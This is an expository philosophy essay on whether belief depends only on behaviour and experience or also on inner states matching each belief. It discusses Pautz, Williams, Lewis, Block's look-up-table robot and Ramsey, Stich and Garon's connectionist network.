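# Do beliefs depend only on behaviour and experience, or also on matching inner states?

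## The two claims and how they are related

Philosophers of mind use the word "belief" for the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be the case. Most beliefs are mundane, and few are in mind at any one time. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that someone has a given belief. Some hold that it depends only on how she acts, what she experiences and what she says. Others hold that it also depends on her having the right inner states, which she never notices.

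The philosopher Adam Pautz (2021) imagines Sally, an early human who lives before anyone has invented language. She sees a ripe tomato, reaches for it and picks it from the vine. It is natural to say that she believes a tomato is there and wants to eat it. Which facts about Sally make that so? She has an experience of something red and round. She moves her arm toward the tomato, and would have moved it elsewhere had the tomato hung elsewhere. Presumably the sight of the tomato also produced a state of her brain that in turn caused her to reach. Sally has all of these together, so studying her more closely will not show which of them her belief depends on. To learn that, one has to imagine or find agents who have some of them without the others.

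### Surface-level facts and hidden facts

Pautz divides the facts into surface-level facts and hidden facts. The surface-level facts, which he calls "a rough miscellany", include whatever an onlooker could observe about an agent, as well as her experiences, her mental imagery, the things she consciously does, the sentences she accepts aloud or in silent speech, and the causal and inferential links between all these. They also include her dispositions, which are standing tendencies like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. Sally, for example, would spit the tomato out if it tasted rotten. The hidden facts concern the states and processes that produce everything the surface-level facts concern, and that nobody experiences, not even the agent.

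So the surface includes more than outward behaviour. If Sally has a headache and conceals it, the headache is still a surface-level fact, because she feels it. Behaviourists, however, counted only actual and potential behaviour as part of the surface. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, draw conclusions or form intentions, but excludes neural states and low-level functional architecture. His view of the surface is close to Pautz's.

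The best-known candidate for a hidden fact about belief is the language of thought, a supposed inner code in which people think, much as a computer runs on machine language. Jerry Fodor, its chief advocate, held that a person believes something when an inner sentence with that meaning is in her "belief box". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, this means only that the sentence plays the right part in her inferences and plans. These inner sentences are different from the sentences of silent speech, which are in a language such as English or Polish and which we notice ourselves running through. If inner sentences exist, they are vehicles of belief. A vehicle is whatever carries a content. On a map, for example, the ink is a vehicle, and its content might be that the river lies north of the mountain.

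### Stating the claims

Surface supervenience is the claim that no two possible agents differ in their beliefs or desires without differing in some surface-level fact. Possible agents include those who could never exist under our laws of nature. J. Robert G. Williams (2021) named the claim in *Reply to Critics* and ascribed it to his critic Pautz. One sort of fact supervenes on another when the first cannot vary while the second stays fixed. For example, the picture on a screen supervenes on the colours of its pixels, because you cannot change the picture without changing the colour of at least one pixel.

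In *Interpretivism*, Alex Byrne describes a more familiar claim of the same form, on which two subjects can differ in belief only if they or their surroundings differ physically in some way. Any difference between their brains meets that condition. Surface supervenience is much more demanding, because a difference between their brains is not enough unless it shows up in what they do, undergo or accept.

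The inner isomorphism constraint is the claim that, necessarily, an agent has beliefs or desires only if they map one to one onto inner states that mediate between its experience and its behaviour. The word "necessarily" means that the claim applies to octopuses and Martians as well as to people. Pautz accepts that human brains may in fact meet this condition, and he thinks it likely that we have a hidden language of thought. But he objects to requiring it for having beliefs at all.

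The words "one to one" are just as important, because they rule out a single inner state that carries many beliefs. Pautz gives three grounds for reading Williams this strictly. First, Williams wrote that agents with the same beliefs must be in "isomorphic" inner states. Second, he wanted different beliefs to be able to play different causal roles. Third, a looser constraint would have allowed the view Williams was arguing against, which Pautz attributes to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, that one state of the whole agent can carry all her beliefs at once. Pautz adds that the constraint presumably covers only "core" beliefs, which are roughly those an agent stores, and not the endless further ones she would form on the spot if asked, such as that tomatoes are smaller than mountains.

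An example from Lewis, quoted in Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* (2004), shows how strict this constraint is. Lewis imagines a sheet of paper that represents Collingwood as east of Fitzroy. If the sheet is covered in sentences, you may be able to tear out a strip with exactly that content, but you can't do this with a map, because any scrap that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will also show other things, such as how far apart they are. Lewis concluded that if minds work like maps, the plural "beliefs" is bogus, like the plural in "the blues" or "the mumps". Stalnaker seems right to disagree, because the plural counts the propositions a person believes, not the inner states that carry them, and one map settles many propositions. A creature that found its way about by a single inner map would therefore have many beliefs without a separate state for each, but the constraint, taken literally,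 would imply that it had none of them.

### Supervenience and constitution

Schwitzgebel accepts that belief supervenes on surface facts, meaning facts about behaviour and experience. But his view, which he calls superficialism, also requires that surface facts constitute or ground belief, because "covariance or supervenience is not enough". One reason to ask for more is that covariation, unlike constitution, can run in both directions. A square's area cannot vary unless its perimeter does, and vice versa, yet it would be odd to say that each makes the other what it is.

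Suppose a follower of Fodor thinks that no agent could have Sally's whole surface without also having Sally's inner sentences. On her view, agents who are alike on the surface are also alike inside, so she can accept surface supervenience and still hold that believing consists in having the inner sentences. Schwitzgebel's formulation rules out this position.

Schwitzgebel models belief on personality traits. To be an extravert is to be disposed to act, feel and think in the way characteristic of extraverts. An extravert's brain produces this pattern of dispositions, but the trait is the pattern itself, so an entity with exactly the same dispositions and a very different brain would be just as extraverted. Schwitzgebel says the same of beliefs, such as the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous.

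Pautz also states his hypothesis in terms of constitution, saying that broadly surface-level facts are the "minimal grounding base" for beliefs and desires. He tests this by holding the surface facts fixed and asking whether any discovery about the hidden facts could change what an agent believes. Strictly, this is a test of supervenience. A single case in which beliefs differed while the surface facts stayed the same would refute the constitutive claim too. Finding no such case would support that claim but not prove it, because beliefs could be constituted by something else that always varies with the surface facts.

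### Two ways to interpret an agent

Williams and Pautz share a good deal of theory. Williams is an interpretationist, and Pautz is sympathetic to the view for some basic beliefs and desires. Interpretationism is the view that an agent's beliefs and desires are the ones assigned by the interpretation that makes the best rational sense of the agent, whether or not anyone actually carries it out. Byrne attributes to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson a version in which the verdict of an idealised interpreter is indispensable to the account. He points out that Lewis asked a different question about a person's beliefs and desires, given all the other facts about that person: "how do the facts determine these facts?"

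An interpretation has to start from something, and starting from what the agent believes would be circular. Davidson started from the sentences a speaker holds true, which leaves nothing to interpret in Sally's case. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, a short summary of his 2020 book of the same title, starts from perception and intention, and compares them to the workings of a thermostat. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the warmth of the room, and it represents the temperature because its function is to respond to temperature. Similarly, Sally's perceptual system enters a state whose function is to respond to round things that reflect red light, and her motor system enters a state whose function is to move her hand in a certain direction. The interpretation can then use the contents of these states as data. Pautz would rather start at least partly from Sally's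 conscious experience, but the next step is the same either way.

That step is a test of rationality. In his review, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz gives the example of Sally, who moves out of the way just in time when an enemy throws a rock at her. The obvious reading is that she believes the rock is coming toward her and wants it not to hit her. A perverse reading, on which she believes the rock is flying away, wants it to hit and hurt her, and believes that stepping aside will magically make it turn round, fits her movements equally well. Both readings make her action a sensible means to her ends, so they can't be separated by what Williams calls structural rationality, which is consistency and the fit of means to ends. Williams therefore adds substantive rationality, which is responsiveness to reasons. Sally is in a perceptual state whose function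 is to respond to approaching objects, so she has a reason to believe that the rock is approaching, and she has every reason not to want a blow on the head. The perverse reading is wrong because it makes her grossly irrational without fitting her movements any better. Sally may still have some foolish beliefs, since the correct interpretation only keeps irrationality as low as the data allow.

It remains to assign the contents, and here one has to decide what to assign them to. Lewis's answer was the whole system. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, reconstructs the simplified model that Lewis used. In it an interpretation is a pair ⟨P, U⟩: P spreads probability over all the ways the world might be, and U scores each of those ways by how much the agent would like it. A total state S of the agent counts as the system ⟨P, U⟩ only if, for any evidence e,

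- an agent in S who receives e moves into a state that counts as ⟨P(·|e), U⟩, where P(·|e) is P updated on e, and
- she then does whatever has the highest expected utility by the new pair.

Let e be the sight of a tomato within reach. P(·|e) then gives most of its weight to worlds in which a tomato hangs in front of Sally, and if U favours worlds in which she eats one, reaching is her best option. Lewis knew that real people are not ideal calculators, so he required only approximate rationality. Because too many pairs of P and U would meet this standard, he added presumptions about what it is reasonable to believe and want. For example, he thought a basic desire for a saucer of mud was unintelligible.

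Nothing in this model picks out a part of Sally that carries the tomato belief by itself. Lewis wrote of the total system, "Maybe it divides into contentful snippets, maybe not." He considered inner representations a plausible guess about the nervous system, but not part of the ordinary concept of belief. Lewis still gave inner states a role. On Elliott's reading, there must be a total state that plays the right causal role, which includes leading to later total states in the right way. Lewis therefore doesn't require a separate vehicle for each belief. Whether he is also committed to surface supervenience is less clear, because it depends on how much of that causal role counts as surface.

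In his 2020 book, Williams assigned contents to the inner states that lie between perception and intention. In Pautz's formulation, taken from the book, an agent has a core belief that p if and only if she is in a distinct, repeatable inner state which plays the role of a belief and to which the most rationalizing interpretation assigns the content p. Sally has two inner states, one belief-like and one desire-like. Interpreting both as about a tomato rationalizes her better than interpreting the first as meaning that a chunk of mud is there and the second as meaning that she will eat a chunk of mud. The mud interpretation would also make sense of her reaching, but it would give her a belief that is plainly false and against her evidence. The structure is close to Fodor's, with a belief box and a separate account of what the sentences in it mean. Williams even supposed that in actual humans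 the states are sentences in a language of thought, though he treated that as a contingent fact about us. He did not treat the requirement of a distinct state for each belief as contingent, and the inner isomorphism constraint follows directly from that requirement.

Chalmers notes in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism* that Williams departs far from the interpretationist tradition. Interpretationists from Frank Ramsey to Lewis began with agents and their behaviour, whereas Williams begins with structured states inside agents. His reason is Ned Block's imagined robot, which answers from a giant look-up table and seems to believe nothing. Schwitzgebel counts Dennett's and Davidson's versions of interpretationism as superficialist, but Williams's 2020 version plainly is not, so interpretationism on its own does not settle whether belief depends on hidden facts.

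### How the claims bear on each other

Suppose that Sally satisfies the constraint, with one brain state for each of her beliefs. Suppose also that she could have a twin who shares every surface-level fact about her but has no such set of states. Surface supervenience implies that the twin believes everything Sally believes, while the constraint implies that the twin believes nothing. Anyone who grants that such a twin is possible must therefore give up at least one of the claims.

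Someone could deny that such a twin is possible, though neither Pautz nor Williams does. If such twins were impossible, both claims could be true together, and Fodor's follower could hold both. Williams observes that the possibility of these cases assumes that hidden facts do not ground the surface facts the twin is supposed to share. If having an experience of red consisted in having a certain kind of brain state, nobody could replace that part of Sally's brain and keep her experiences the same. Pautz answers this objection, for the more extreme of his two cases, by saying that even if experiences are in fact physical, they are not necessarily physical.

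Both claims can also be false. They are both false if at least one possible agent has beliefs without matching inner states and at least one pair of surface duplicates differs in some belief. These two cases are consistent with each other and need not involve the same agents.

Williams stresses that the burdens of proof are uneven. The constraint is a claim about every possible believer, so a single exception refutes it. A twin provides that exception if it has beliefs on at least one way of filling in its hidden details. Surface supervenience is a claim about every possible pair of surface duplicates, so establishing it requires showing that the beliefs stay the same on every way of filling in the details. A reader who agrees that a twin surely believes there is a tomato, and concludes that hidden facts never matter, has generalised from some cases to all cases.

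In 2021 the journal *Analysis* ran a symposium on Williams's book with three critics, Pautz, Chalmers and Imogen Dickie. Pautz argued that the constraint was too strong. He described one twin whose behaviour comes from a neural network and another with no brain at all, and thought both would obviously share the original's beliefs. He proposed instead a modified interpretationism that makes no reference to inner vehicles. On this account, an agent believes that p if either the most rationalizing interpretation assigns the belief directly to her, as with Sally and the tomato, or she is disposed to accept a sentence of a public language that means that p.

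Williams found it plausible that at least some such twins would have beliefs, so he gave up the constraint. Chalmers had given him another reason to do so by objecting that the book offered no account of thinkers without a language of thought. Williams agreed, since he had always meant his theory to cover creatures that think with maps. He did not accept surface supervenience, because he thinks that a conscious being whose inner workings amounted to a look-up table could match Sally on the surface and still lack her beliefs. His revised account lets the way an agent is built determine what kind of interpretation applies to it. Williams therefore rejects both claims, but he and Pautz still disagree about whether two agents with the same surface could ever differ in belief because of their inner workings.

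## A robot that answers from a giant table

Williams drew the inner isomorphism constraint from a thought experiment that Ned Block published almost forty years before Williams's book. Block's 1981 paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a machine that could carry on any conversation but had, in his view, "the intelligence of a toaster".

Block was arguing against a descendant of the Turing test. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Block thought human judges were too easy to fool, since a program of about two hundred lines had already taken people in for short stretches by picking out key words and turning them into a psychiatrist's questions. So he replaced the judge with a definition that counts a thing as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.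 By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He chose the word "capacity" so that a paralysed person, or someone who prefers to look stupid, would still qualify. Block's machine satisfies this definition, which is about as good as a purely behavioural account can get.

### How the machine works

The table starts with every string of sentences that a person could type one after another within an hour. There are finitely many of these strings because English has finitely many words. Most are nonsense, so a very large team of programmers keeps only those that read as a conversation between a judge and the machine, in which every second sentence is the machine's and is a sensible thing to say at that point. The judge's sentences need not be sensible. The programmers write all the machine's replies for one character, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, so that it seems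 to have a definite personality and history.

When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine then finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types out its fourth sentence, and so on. Block also describes a version in which the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree, with one reply to each possible opening remark and one reply to each thing the judge might say next. Neither version works anything out during the conversation, so if the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it beforehand for that exact place.

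The judge can't expose the machine within the hour, because whatever she types, the list contains a string that continues the conversation with a sensible reply. A day-long test would need a longer list but no new idea. A judge who went on past the end of the list would expose the machine, but Block points out that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years either. One could object that people with unlimited memory who never died or got bored could go on for ever, whereas the table would still run out. Block concedes this, but stating the objection requires talking about the mechanisms inside people, which the behavioural definition was supposed to do without.

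The same method works for a robot. Block imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras, passing on a series of pictures, each a grid of black and white cells. Only finitely many sequences of such pictures can occur in a given time, so the programmers could list what a person would do after each one. The resulting robot, which philosophers call Blockhead, would reach for ripe tomatoes and dodge rocks just as Sally does.

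### The size of the table

Present-day language models break text into word-pieces, which are short words or parts of longer ones. Suppose there are 50,000 different pieces and the table covers inputs of 20 pieces, roughly one sentence. The number of possible inputs is

50,000²⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴, and each needs its own entry. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is around 10⁸⁰. This table would cover only the judge's opening remark.

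Leaving out the gibberish, which makes up most of those inputs, doesn't make the machine feasible. Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. He supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, allows a hundred sentences for an hour's conversation, and arrives at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. The tree has to branch only at the judge's fifty sentences, which gives about 10⁷⁵⁰ paths on the same figures. Block also suggests restricting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, but that still leaves about 4 × 10⁵⁸ strings of twenty words.

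No trained neural network can be a table of this kind. A network with a trillion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, has one weight for every 10⁸² entries in the smallest table for ordinary English above. It may have memorised some passages, but for nearly all inputs it has to compute an answer, using the same weights for enormous numbers of different inputs. So even someone who is sure that Blockhead believes nothing can't conclude from that alone that a network believes nothing.

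Block's machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition he attacks is a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head. Logical possibility is also enough to test Williams's constraint, because the constraint covers every possible agent. Still, nobody has met anything like Blockhead, so it is reasonable to wonder how far to trust our reactions to it.

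### From Blockhead to the constraint

Block wrote about intelligence, but he also held that his machine has no mental states, which would include beliefs. Williams's argument starts from that verdict. It can be set out in steps:

1. Blockhead has all of Sally's dispositions to act on the evidence of its senses.
2. Blockhead has no beliefs or desires.
3. Such dispositions are therefore not enough for belief, and Sally must have something that Blockhead lacks.
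4. Sally has a distinct inner state for each of her beliefs, standing between her perception and her action. Blockhead has only the table and a current place in it.
5. The best explanation of step 2 is that Blockhead lacks such states, and that this alone is what deprives it of beliefs.
6. So nothing that lacks such states, in any possible world, has beliefs.

The argument needs the word "alone" in step 5. If the missing states were just one of several defects that together disqualify Blockhead, another creature might lack them and still have beliefs. In Pautz's report of the argument, Blockhead likewise lacks beliefs "only because" it violates the constraint.

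Williams aimed the argument at the Lewis–Stalnaker view, on which one state of the whole agent can carry all her beliefs. Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, wrote that "the contentful unit is the entire system of beliefs and desires". In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) had said that interpreting such a system requires a scheme that takes an agent's total physical state at a moment and yields her attitudes. The correct scheme is the one that does best over all the agents of her kind, at all times and in various circumstances they might have been in. He compares this to interpreting a mass-produced calculator, where a hardware state counts as having a certain number in register 17 because of what that state generally does in calculators of that model. The state therefore counts as having that number in the register even in a defective calculator.

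Lewis says his theory differs from behaviourism because it interprets an inner state by the behaviour that state is apt to cause, whereas a behaviourist interprets the subject by how the subject is disposed to behave. But Blockhead has such an inner state. At any moment it is at some place in its tree, which reflects everything that has happened to it so far. Each new input moves it to another place, which fixes what it does next. We can assign to each place the beliefs and desires Sally would have after the same history. The sight of a tomato then moves Blockhead from a place assigned Sally's earlier beliefs to one assigned her updated beliefs, and it reaches for the tomato. This meets the two conditions in the simplified model of Lewis's theory, so the model seems to imply that Blockhead believes whatever Sally believes. Williams avoids this conclusion by interpreting smaller states, since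 no part of Blockhead could be the belief about the tomato.

Interpreting smaller states also lets different beliefs have different effects. Lewis accepted that this would not be true of a map-like mind. In such a mind, a single belief isn't the sort of thing that can cause anything. But we can still say that Sally reached because she has beliefs according to which a tomato is there.

The argument weakens Lewis's position less than it first appears to. In the 1983 postscripts, he even thought the scheme should identify certain attitudes with partial states of the body. More importantly, the claim that one state can carry many beliefs does not imply that every state with the right inputs and outputs carries them, so a defender of the single state could disqualify Blockhead on some other ground. Williams's argument therefore works only if no other ground is as good as his.

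### Other explanations of the verdict

Block thinks Blockhead is unintelligent because of the way it produces its behaviour. He compares it to a chess player, Jones, who takes on two grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves on to the other. The brilliance of Jones's play is the grandmasters', and Blockhead similarly echoes its programmers. Block doesn't think this borrowing is the basic problem, because the same machine would be just as stupid if a cosmic accident had thrown it together without programmers. Its processing would still be "of the most elementary sort". He thinks it lacks a certain richness, which perhaps has to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. Block wishes he could say more about this, but his argument doesn't require it, since you can refute a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive without knowing what life is.

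Block's explanation sets a much weaker requirement for being a believer than the constraint does. He argues that Martians whose psychology worked quite differently from ours would still be intelligent, and that denying this would be chauvinism. He excludes certain ways of producing behaviour but doesn't require any particular one. A creature that reasoned with a single inner map might be rich enough internally to meet his requirement, though it would violate the constraint.

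A small change to Blockhead separates the two explanations. Suppose the engineers add a row of switches, one for each belief Sally might have. Each entry in the table lists which switches to turn on, and a second table gives a movement for every pattern of switches. The machine now has a distinct inner state for each belief, and these states connect input to output, but it still only looks things up. It seems no more of a believer than before. If so, the lack of distinct states wasn't the original machine's only problem. Williams could answer that the switches don't play the role of beliefs, because no switch turns on another the way one belief leads to another in reasoning. That is a fair answer, but it makes the problem how the states interact, which brings his view closer to Block's.

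Block doubts that a robot lacks thoughts only when its processing is elementary. He describes a robot whose computer holds a description of your psychological mechanisms and deduces from it what you would do. Its processing is not elementary and it needs no enormous table, but Block thinks it arguably has no thoughts. He asks us to imagine replacing the computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and works from a manual. When asked for its favourite philosopher, the robot answers "Heraclitus", because the person has worked out that you would make that noise. Block admits that he only sketches this argument, and that intuitions about such creatures are easy to manipulate.

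Pautz holds that Blockhead lacks beliefs because it is not conscious. On the theory he prefers, belief requires conscious experience and the right causal and inferential connections to it. An advantage of this explanation is that it is compatible with surface supervenience, since, as Williams concedes, an unconscious robot is not Sally's surface duplicate, however well it imitates her. A disadvantage is that it implies that no unconscious system has beliefs, not even a robot with a well-stocked belief box and sound inferences. Anyone who thinks that this robot has beliefs needs another explanation of why Blockhead lacks them. And if a conscious being could run on a look-up table, Pautz's explanation would not count against its having beliefs.

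### Granting Blockhead beliefs

Some philosophers would stop the argument at step 2. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that a robot which behaved in the ways essential to a speaker would have as good a claim as a human to implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Taken literally, that covers Blockhead. A behaviourist who assigns whatever attitudes best fit the subject's dispositions would have to agree. On the version of interpretationism that Byrne finds in Dennett and Davidson, an ideal interpreter can't be wrong about what someone believes. Whether Blockhead has beliefs on this view depends on what the interpreter knows. If she knows only its behaviour, she will take it for a believer, but if she can also inspect the table, she might not.

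Dennett tried to exclude the machine by proposing to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search, in which every added step multiplies the resources needed. Block replied that this gives up the behavioural view, since the new condition concerns what happens inside the system. He added that human brains may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful, as his own machine might in a short test.

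Probably the best reason to say Blockhead has beliefs is that its behaviour is so easy to understand as a believer's. Anyone living with it would predict what it did by asking what it thought and wanted, and would be right as often as with Sally. Block doesn't claim to know what he would say if people turned out to work the same way. On one theory of what the word "intelligent" refers to, he would then have to admit that his machine is intelligent, though he thinks common sense and psychology both show that we are nothing like it. Most people who hear how Blockhead works seem to stop crediting it with beliefs, but a committed behaviourist need not share that reaction. If Blockhead has beliefs, there is nothing for Williams's constraint to explain.

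### Choosing between the explanations

Even those who accept the verdict can't use it to choose an explanation, because all three imply it. They differ only over other systems:

| What deprives Blockhead of beliefs | Blockhead | Blockhead with a switch for each belief | Unconscious robot that reasons with inner sentences | Conscious creature that reasons with one inner map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
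| No distinct inner states | no beliefs | not ruled out | not ruled out | no beliefs |
| Processing too elementary | no beliefs | no beliefs | not ruled out | not ruled out |
| No consciousness | no beliefs | no beliefs | no beliefs | not ruled out |

The last column gives a reason against the constraint to anyone who, like Williams, accepts that a creature can think with maps. Williams gave up the constraint but still wanted to exclude Blockhead. On his revised account, one first finds the most fine-grained kind of interpretation that suits the way a creature is built. For a creature that thinks in inner sentences, this kind assigns contents to the words and sentences, and for one that thinks with maps, it assigns them to the maps. The coarsest kind pairs the whole agent at a moment with a set of beliefs and desires. The correct interpretation is the most rationalizing one of the kind that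 suits the creature. Williams argues that Sally's correct interpretation can't also be Blockhead's, because it assigns contents to inner states and Blockhead "is not in the same or even isomorphic states".

That is true, but it doesn't establish that Blockhead has no beliefs. Williams wants a creature that thinks with maps to have beliefs, possibly the same ones as Sally's, even though it doesn't share her inner sentences either. Blockhead needs an interpretation that suits its own construction, and the coarsest kind seems to be available, which pairs each place in the table with the beliefs Sally would have had after the same history. To rule that out, Williams needs a reason why using a map is a way of having beliefs and looking up an entry is not. Block's remark that the processing is too elementary might supply one, but only if someone can explain how rich the processing must be for belief.

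## A twin whose behaviour comes from a neural network

A neural network computes its answers instead of looking them up, but it need not have a separate inner state for each thing it gets right. Pautz's first counterexample to the constraint is a conscious creature with such a network for a brain. Its processing is far from elementary, but it lacks the distinct states that Williams found missing in Blockhead. If the creature has beliefs, the constraint is false.

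It is easiest to see what the creature lacks in a network small enough to describe completely. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) built such a network to argue that if human memory works as this network does, nobody has any beliefs.

### Sixteen sentences in one network

A connectionist network consists of simple units joined by links. Each unit has a numerical level of activation, and each link has a weight that determines how strongly one unit affects the next. To get a unit's activation, you multiply each incoming activation by its link's weight, then add up the results and a fixed number called the unit's bias. In networks of this type, you usually then convert the total to a number between 0 and 1.

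Ramsey and colleagues' first network, Network A, has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. If every unit is linked to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases, so 73 adjustable numbers hold all its information. Each input encodes a short sentence, with eight digits for the subject and eight for the predicate. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111 and "Cats have fur" is 11001100 00001111. An output close to 1 means "true" and one close to 0 means "false".

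They trained the network by backpropagation. This procedure compares the output with the correct answer, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The table gives the sixteen training sentences, two more that they tested on Network A afterwards, and one they used only for a second network.

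| | fur | paws | fleas | legs | scales | fins | gills | eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have | true | true | true | true | false | false | | |
| Cats have | true | true | true | true (untrained) | false (untrained) | false | false | |
| Fish have | | | false | false | true | true | true | true (second network) |

Network A gave the right answers about whether cats have legs and whether they have scales, although neither sentence was in its training set. This is presumably because the training sentences about cats closely resemble those about dogs. A look-up table with sixteen entries would have had no answer for either sentence.

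No separate part of Network A holds the information that dogs have fur, because any one weight helps to produce the answers to many different sentences. "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each switch on eight input units, and six of these are the same. The two sentences therefore share most of their active links to the hidden units, as well as all four hidden units and everything after them. In an older type of model, the semantic network of the psychologists Collins and Quillian, each proposition has its own node with links to the concepts it involves, and you can delete that node without affecting the rest.

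To show what adding one piece of information involves, Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, Network B, on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this would add a single node. The differences between Networks A and B were "many and widespread", and no separate part of Network B stored the new sentence. This comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they trained Network B separately instead of adding a sentence to Network A. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on exactly the same sentences would normally differ in many places too. But their main point depends only on Network A, which stores sixteen sentences without a separate place for any of them.

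They also point out that one could train any number of such networks, each on a few more or a few fewer sentences. All of them would contain the information that dogs have fur, but they would have nothing in common that a connectionist could describe in terms of units and weights. Yet we ordinarily treat people who believe that dogs have fur as alike in a psychologically important way.

### The argument that there are no beliefs

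Ramsey and colleagues think this conflicts with how people ordinarily understand beliefs. They use "propositional modularity" to mean that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete states with meanings, which help cause other beliefs and desires and, in the end, behaviour.

A state is functionally discrete if a person can gain or lose it on its own. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Egan (1995) qualifies this slightly in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, noting that beliefs usually come and go in small clusters. Someone who forgets that he has unplugged the phone also forgets that he has unplugged something. The meanings of beliefs matter because we predict what people will do from what their beliefs are about. Someone who believes that the train will be late if there is snow in the mountains, and then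 learns that there is snow, will probably conclude that the train will be late.

The causal part of the definition is the hardest for networks to meet. Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. When Clouseau concludes that he is, we assume there is a fact about which belief he used, or whether he used both. He may have known about the hotel for years without thinking of it on this occasion. In Network A, by contrast, it makes no sense to ask whether the information about dogs' paws played a causal role when the network produced its answer about dogs' fur.

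Propositional modularity is a claim about how people ordinarily think of beliefs, while the inner isomorphism constraint is a claim about what every possible believer must be like. If modularity is part of what makes something a belief, then something like the constraint follows.

The argument of Ramsey and colleagues has four steps:

1. Everyday psychology is a theory, and beliefs are among the things it posits.
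2. According to that theory, beliefs have propositional modularity.
3. Nothing in a network like Network A has propositional modularity.
4. So if human memory is a network of this kind, nothing inside us is similar enough to what the theory posits to count as a belief.

Step 4 requires more than showing that everyday psychology is mistaken. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but Copernicus did not show that there are no planets. Scientists did decide that there was no caloric, the fluid that chemists once identified with heat, because molecular motion was too unlike it. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for telling these cases apart and admit that the decision is "a judgment call". They think beliefs would turn out not to exist, like caloric. The philosopher William Lycan, whom they quote, was willing to give up large parts of our everyday theory of belief and conclude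 only that we had been wrong about beliefs. They object that by his standard phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, would exist after all, as oxygen.

They do not claim that human memory is such a network. Someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the argument to conclude that memory must work differently. They expected Fodor to be pleased with the argument for that reason. They also restrict the argument to networks that are supposed to describe thinking itself and not just the hardware beneath it. A network could run a program that stores and combines inner sentences, and its beliefs could be modular at the level of the program even if its weights looked jumbled.

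Several people suggested places in Network A where its beliefs might be. One is the pattern of values that its four hidden units take when a sentence is the input. For "Dogs have fur", Ramsey and colleagues give these values as 21, 75, 73 and 12. The values define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each sentence has its own point. But a pattern lasts only while its sentence is the input, and the network has only one pattern at a time, whereas people hold many beliefs at once and can keep them for years. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, for example, though you may not have thought about it before today.

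Block and the philosopher Frank Jackson proposed the network's disposition to produce the pattern, which lasts longer than the pattern itself. Network A keeps its disposition to reach the point for "Dogs have fur" whatever its current input. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such dispositions can't act separately, so nothing would make it true that Clouseau's disposition concerning the train had an effect while his disposition concerning the hotel did not. This seems right, but it matters only if beliefs have to be separate causes. On Schwitzgebel's view, believing something is having a pattern of dispositions, so a network can have beliefs even if its dispositions can't act separately.

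### Pautz's *Homo habilis*

One can also accept that a creature's behaviour comes from a connectionist network and still say that it has beliefs, by denying that beliefs have to be modular. Pautz's example is meant to make this response seem natural. In the example, you are a member of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, with many basic beliefs and desires and a separate brain state for each. You have a twin in another possible world with the same experiences and behavioural dispositions. A connectionist network connects the twin's experiences to its behaviour, and Pautz stipulates that this network can't be divided into separate states that match yours, "even at an abstract upper-level".

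Without that stipulation, a defender of the constraint could say that the matching states exist but are hard to find. Ramsey and colleagues discuss a comparison with a word processor, which may scatter parts of a sentence over a computer's memory. Nobody could point to where the sentence is, but someone who knew enough could delete it and leave the others alone. They concede that a network might contain a hidden code of this kind, though they want to see evidence for it. Pautz's twin has no such code. Because the twin is a *Homo habilis* without language, nobody can suggest that his beliefs are the sentences he accepts either.

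The constraint implies that the twin, like Blockhead and for the same reason, believes nothing. Pautz finds this implausible. The twin vividly sees a tomato and reaches for it, so in Pautz's view he must believe that something red and round is in front of him.

If Williams had kept the constraint by counting the twin's dispositions as his inner states, he could no longer have used it to explain why Blockhead has no beliefs. The twin has all your behavioural dispositions, so something in him would match each of your beliefs. But Blockhead has all of Sally's behavioural dispositions, so it would satisfy the constraint too.

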